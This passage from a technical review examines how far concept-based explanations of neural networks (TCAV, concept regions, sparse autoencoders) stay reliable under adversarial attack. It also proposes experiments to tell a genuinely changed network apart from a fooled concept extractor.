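The benefit may have little to do with concepts. Each class has a fixed list of concepts, so the additional layer is a second classifier that encodes its labels differently, and the check measures whether the two classifiers agree. Comparing this layer with a second classifier that uses random groups of classes, or ordinary labels, would show whether the choice of concepts matters.

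Dankworth and colleagues propose searching for images that violate a rule, such as "a stop sign must be red", before anyone attacks the network. Their position paper does not include full experiments, so it is unknown how often such searches would succeed or whether correcting the violations would make a network more robust.

In a CBM, one can check part of such a rule without any images. Suppose the network answers "stop sign" only if three times the "octagonal" score plus twice the "red" score is greater than 4, where both scores are between 0 and 1. If the "red" score is 0, the total is at most 3, so the network cannot answer "stop sign". This proof covers only the answer layer, and an attacker can still make the concept predictor detect red on a blue sign.

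## How far an extracted concept set can be trusted as an explanation

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from the concepts it detects, so an attacker can change the answer by making the model detect red on a blue sign. When researchers extract concepts from a network that is already trained, the network usually doesn't use the resulting measurements to compute its answers. If a measurement changes under attack, the network may be processing the image differently, or the attack may have affected only the measurement method.

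An attack can change a concept reading without changing the class score, or change the score without changing the reading. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The network's "zebra" score is the first number, and an extractor computes its "stripes" reading as the first plus four times the second. An attack that raises the second number by 0.5 raises the "stripes" reading by 2 and doesn't change the "zebra" score. If the two formulas were swapped, the same attack would raise the score by 2 and not change the reading. A small change $\Delta$ in the activation shifts the reading by $v \cdot \Delta$ and the score by $g \cdot \Delta$, where $v$ is the concept direction and $g$ is the gradient of the score. Unless $v$ and $g$ are parallel, some changes affect only one of the two.

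### Attacking the examples of a concept

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, by Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge (2023), shows how much an explanation can change while the network stays the same. They attacked TCAV, which represents a concept by the vector that separates example images from random ones. They left the network and the images to be explained untouched, and altered only the 40 example images of a concept such as "striped", by at most 8/255 per pixel value. For each example $x_i$, PGD looked for the perturbation

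$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x_i + \delta) - \mu\|$$

where $f$ gives the activations of the chosen layer and $\mu$ is the average activation of 1,000 unrelated images. In a targeted version, $\mu$ is the average for a different concept.

Each TCAV test was repeated with 70 sets of random images so that the result wouldn't depend on any one set. In an ImageNet classifier, the attack made "scaly" look much less important for several classes of snake, although at one layer the score for green snakes hardly fell. A targeted version of the attack made "corgi", "dumbbell" and "bubbly" all look more important for the class "honeycomb". Perturbations made on this classifier also lowered the importance of stripes for zebras in two networks with different architectures.

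The same perturbations disrupted a method that generates pictures of what a unit responds to and steers them towards a concept. On a scale of visual difference, the pictures from two clean runs with different example images were 0.26 apart, while the attacked pictures were 1.39 and 1.34 away from them. Adding random noise to the examples produced most of this effect without an attack. The noisy pictures were 1.21 and 1.14 away from the clean ones, and only 0.36 away from the attacked ones.

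The experiment doesn't fully separate the vulnerability of the concept extraction method from that of the network, because the attack works by changing the network's own activations for the example images. An adversarially trained network should resist such changes better, so its concept vectors would probably look more stable. A comparison that found this greater stability might therefore only be measuring the network's robustness again.

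### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that a single vector is often the wrong description of a concept. Suppose the activations for tigers lie near (1,1), zebras near (−1,−1), lions near (1,−1) and cows near (−1,1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, but no line separates the striped ones from the plain ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore train a classifier with a curved boundary, which marks out a region $R_C$ where concept $C$ is present. Their score for class $k$ is the share of its images $X_k$ whose activations fall in that region:

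$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : f(x) \in R_C\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Region-based scores matched the true share of images in each class that show the concept more closely than TCAV scores did. On handwritten digits, the correlation with that share was 1.00 for region-based scores and 0.60 for TCAV. On bird photographs, it was 0.86 and 0.52. For example, TCAV wrongly linked yellow wings to American crows and showed no link between curves and the digit 2.

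These figures show how much TCAV and the region score can disagree about one network, but not which of them correctly explains its outputs. TCAV measures whether moving the activations towards a concept raises the class score, while the region score measures whether the concept is present in the activations. A network could represent the curve in a 2 without using it to classify the digit.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested their scores under attack. They perturbed digits by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the changes that shifted the network's prediction most. The correlation with the true shares stayed at 0.99 when they attacked 20% of the test images and fell to 0.90 when they attacked all of them.

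The correlation can stay high under attack even when many individual concept readings become wrong. If an attack lowered every score of 1 to 0.6 and raised every score of 0 to 0.4, the correlation would still be 1, but 40% of the readings would be wrong. A reading can also stay correct while the network's answer changes. Both 8 and 9 count as having loops and curves, so an attack that turned an 8 into a 9 could leave both readings unchanged.

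### Concept shifts and fragile layers

A more ambitious test is whether changes in concept readings can locate a network's weak points. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE in which some entries stand for named concepts such as "beard". These entries were trained on other models' labels of whether and where each concept appears. Another 36 entries were free to capture whatever else the layer contained.

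They attacked images with FGSM and measured how far the concept scores at each layer shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. They then retrained one layer at a time on clean and attacked images, expecting that retraining the layers with the largest shifts would bring the largest gains. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 that classifies faces by gender. Before retraining, it classified 39.75% of the attacked images correctly.

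| Retrained layer | Concept shift before | Concept shift after | Gain in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.035 | 15.70 points |
| 7 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 21.44 points |
| 9 | 0.087 | 0.054 | 20.76 points |
| 12 | 0.095 | 0.072 | 23.78 points |
| 14 | 0.098 | 0.087 | 27.34 points |
| 17 | 0.109 | 0.106 | 28.33 points |

The first and last columns have a correlation of 0.96. The published figures give correlations between 0.77 and 0.88 for a vision transformer on the same faces and for both architectures on ImageNet. The prediction holds fairly well, but each correlation covers only six or seven layers of one network. In this ResNet, the shift also grows steadily with depth, and later layers have far more weights to adjust. Depth alone, or the shift in the raw activations, might predict the gains without any concepts.

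The third column is harder to reconcile with the idea that unstable concepts cause the errors. Retraining layer 17 raised accuracy on attacked images the most but left the concept shift almost unchanged, while retraining layer 5 nearly halved the shift but raised accuracy the least. These gains are for FGSM only and may not carry over to PGD.

The clearest evidence that concept extraction can be disrupted without much change in the model comes from language models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny input changes can shift the concept readings of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) while barely altering the model's activations. The step that keeps an SAE sparse could be one cause. If an SAE keeps only its strongest entry, and two entries have strengths of 1.00 and 0.99, raising the second by 0.02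 would replace one concept with the other.

### Why extractors disagree

Different SAEs can also return different concepts from the same activations when nobody is attacking. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, trace this to the encoder. After a linear step, the usual encoders replace the result $v$ with the nearest point in a set $S$ of permitted values:

$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

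A standard SAE can represent an input as any list of nonnegative numbers, while TopK also limits the list to at most $k$ positive numbers. These constraints determine which inputs can activate an entry. In a standard SAE, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates from everything else. TopK separates concepts by angle and builds in the assumption that each concept needs the same number of dimensions.

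Suppose three concepts produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 along the same line. An entry of a standard SAE is active on one side of a threshold, so it can isolate the third concept by being active above 2.5, or the first by being active below 1.5, but no single entry can isolate the second. A TopK SAE has trouble with all three because they point in the same direction. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that measures distances to learned reference points, and an entry with its reference point at 2 could isolate the second concept.

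Tests on artificial data confirmed this, using the F1 score, which is 1 if an entry is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. Standard SAEs scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on a concept that no flat boundary could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, the concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK accounted for 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ was larger than the concept's dimension. SpaDE also had the cleanest entries on activations from DINOv2, a large vision model, though the "concepts" in that test were just ten image classes.

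This matters for robustness because adversarial training could change how concepts are arranged. If it moved the middle concept off the line, a standard SAE would find a concept in the robust network that it had missed in the non-robust one, even though both networks distinguish it.

An attack can cause a similar problem within one network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat a concept as a direction from those that treat it as a point. Point-based methods can reconstruct only activations that lie between their points. With points at 0 and 3, such a method would reconstruct an attacked activation of 5 as 3, while a direction-based method could reconstruct it as 5. The two methods would then give different values for how strongly the attack had activated the concept.

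### Descriptions and effects

Even a stable concept can mislead if its description doesn't match its effect. Researchers usually describe an SAE entry by the inputs that activate it, which doesn't show how the entry affects the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described both the activating inputs and the output effects of entries from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among 215 entries with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% responded to one meaning and promoted another. For example, one entry responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, and another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

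Much of this is expected from a model that predicts the next word, since the name of a resort is a natural continuation of a text about tourism. Only 7% of the entries had no clear connection between the two ends. Similarly, a name like "fur" doesn't reveal which classes a concept supports in an image classifier. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead describes visual concepts by their effects, using a language model to explain what changes when researchers intervene on the image network.

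The effect can also vary from one input to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE entry in many contexts and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in Gemma's output scores each time. They measured consistency by the average cosine similarity between these changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

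$C$ is 1 if removing an entry always lowers the same scores in the same proportions, and 0 if removing it lowers only the "dog" score in one context and only the "cat" score in another. Few entries had a consistent direction of effect.

A causal test can show that entries in a concept set matter even when their descriptions give little idea of what changing their activations will do. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, removing nine selected entries together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other entries, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

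### Separating a changed network from a fooled instrument

Agreement between extractors is useful evidence if the extractors rely on different assumptions. Two SAEs of the same type could make the same mistake, but NMF, SpaDE and a region classifier are less likely to share one. Even so, agreement shows only that the activations changed in a recognisable way. Finding out whether that change caused the wrong answer requires intervening on the concept. The explanation also has to be tested by predicting the robustness of other networks, to see whether it holds beyond those it was based on.

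A test could start with a standard and a robust ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, plus a standard one stopped early to match the robust one's accuracy on unaltered images. Training a separate SAE for each network would make them hard to compare, a problem that *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) raises about an earlier study of language models. One could instead train a joint SAE, as Bereska and colleagues proposed, which reconstructs the activations of all three networks from the same list of concept activities. Some entries in the list should be allowed to apply to only one network, since a fully shared list could hide real differences.

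The next step is to attack the standard network and look for entries whose activity changes more under attack than under random noise that moves the activations equally far. An entry becomes a candidate only if its change also appears with a second type of extractor. Suppose this leaves 20 candidates, most of them for fine textures. For each attacked image, one then resets only these entries to their values on the clean image and adds just the resulting difference to the activation, so that the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result.

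If resetting the candidate entries corrects 60% of the wrong answers, and resetting 20 other entries that changed equally strongly corrects 10%, the candidates contribute to the errors. If both resets correct about 10%, the candidates' readings changed but don't explain the errors. This test works best at a middle layer, because close to the output almost any change towards the correct class would help.

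In the robust network, one would do the reverse by taking the concept changes that the attack caused in the standard network and adding them to clean activations, along the robust network's directions for the same entries. This distinguishes two explanations that look identical from the readings alone.

| Resetting the candidates in the standard network | Adding the changes to the robust network | Likely explanation |
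|---|---|---|
| Corrects many answers | Causes few errors | The robust network doesn't depend on these concepts |
| Corrects many answers | Causes many errors | Both networks depend on them, but the robust one's earlier layers block the attack |
| No better than matched entries | Either result | The readings don't explain the standard network's errors |

Resetting requires the clean image, so it can't be used as a defence. To measure robustness, one would remove the candidates from the standard network for every image, then attack the edited network from scratch, using both AutoAttack and attacks designed for the edit. The budget should be small, perhaps 1/255, so that a modest improvement is detectable. The control is again to remove matched entries instead. If accuracy under attack rose from, say, 66% to 75% without the candidates but stayed at 66% without the matched entries, the concepts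 would be a source of vulnerability.

Finally, one would settle on the candidate concepts and a formula before looking at any new networks. The formula could multiply how far a small perturbation can move each concept's reading by how much that reading affects the network's answer, then sum these products over all the concepts. At least some of the robust new networks should owe their robustness to something other than adversarial training. Each new network would need its own encoder, fitted on clean images to reproduce the existing concept readings.

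The concept-based prediction would also have to be more accurate than one based on the length of the gradient of the network's output, which needs no concepts. This would be hard because the chain rule computes the gradient from the same two quantities, the effect of the pixels on the layer and the effect of the layer on the answer. A formula that included every concept would nearly recalculate the gradient. Concepts would add something only if a few of them, chosen in advance, predicted robustness better than the whole gradient did.
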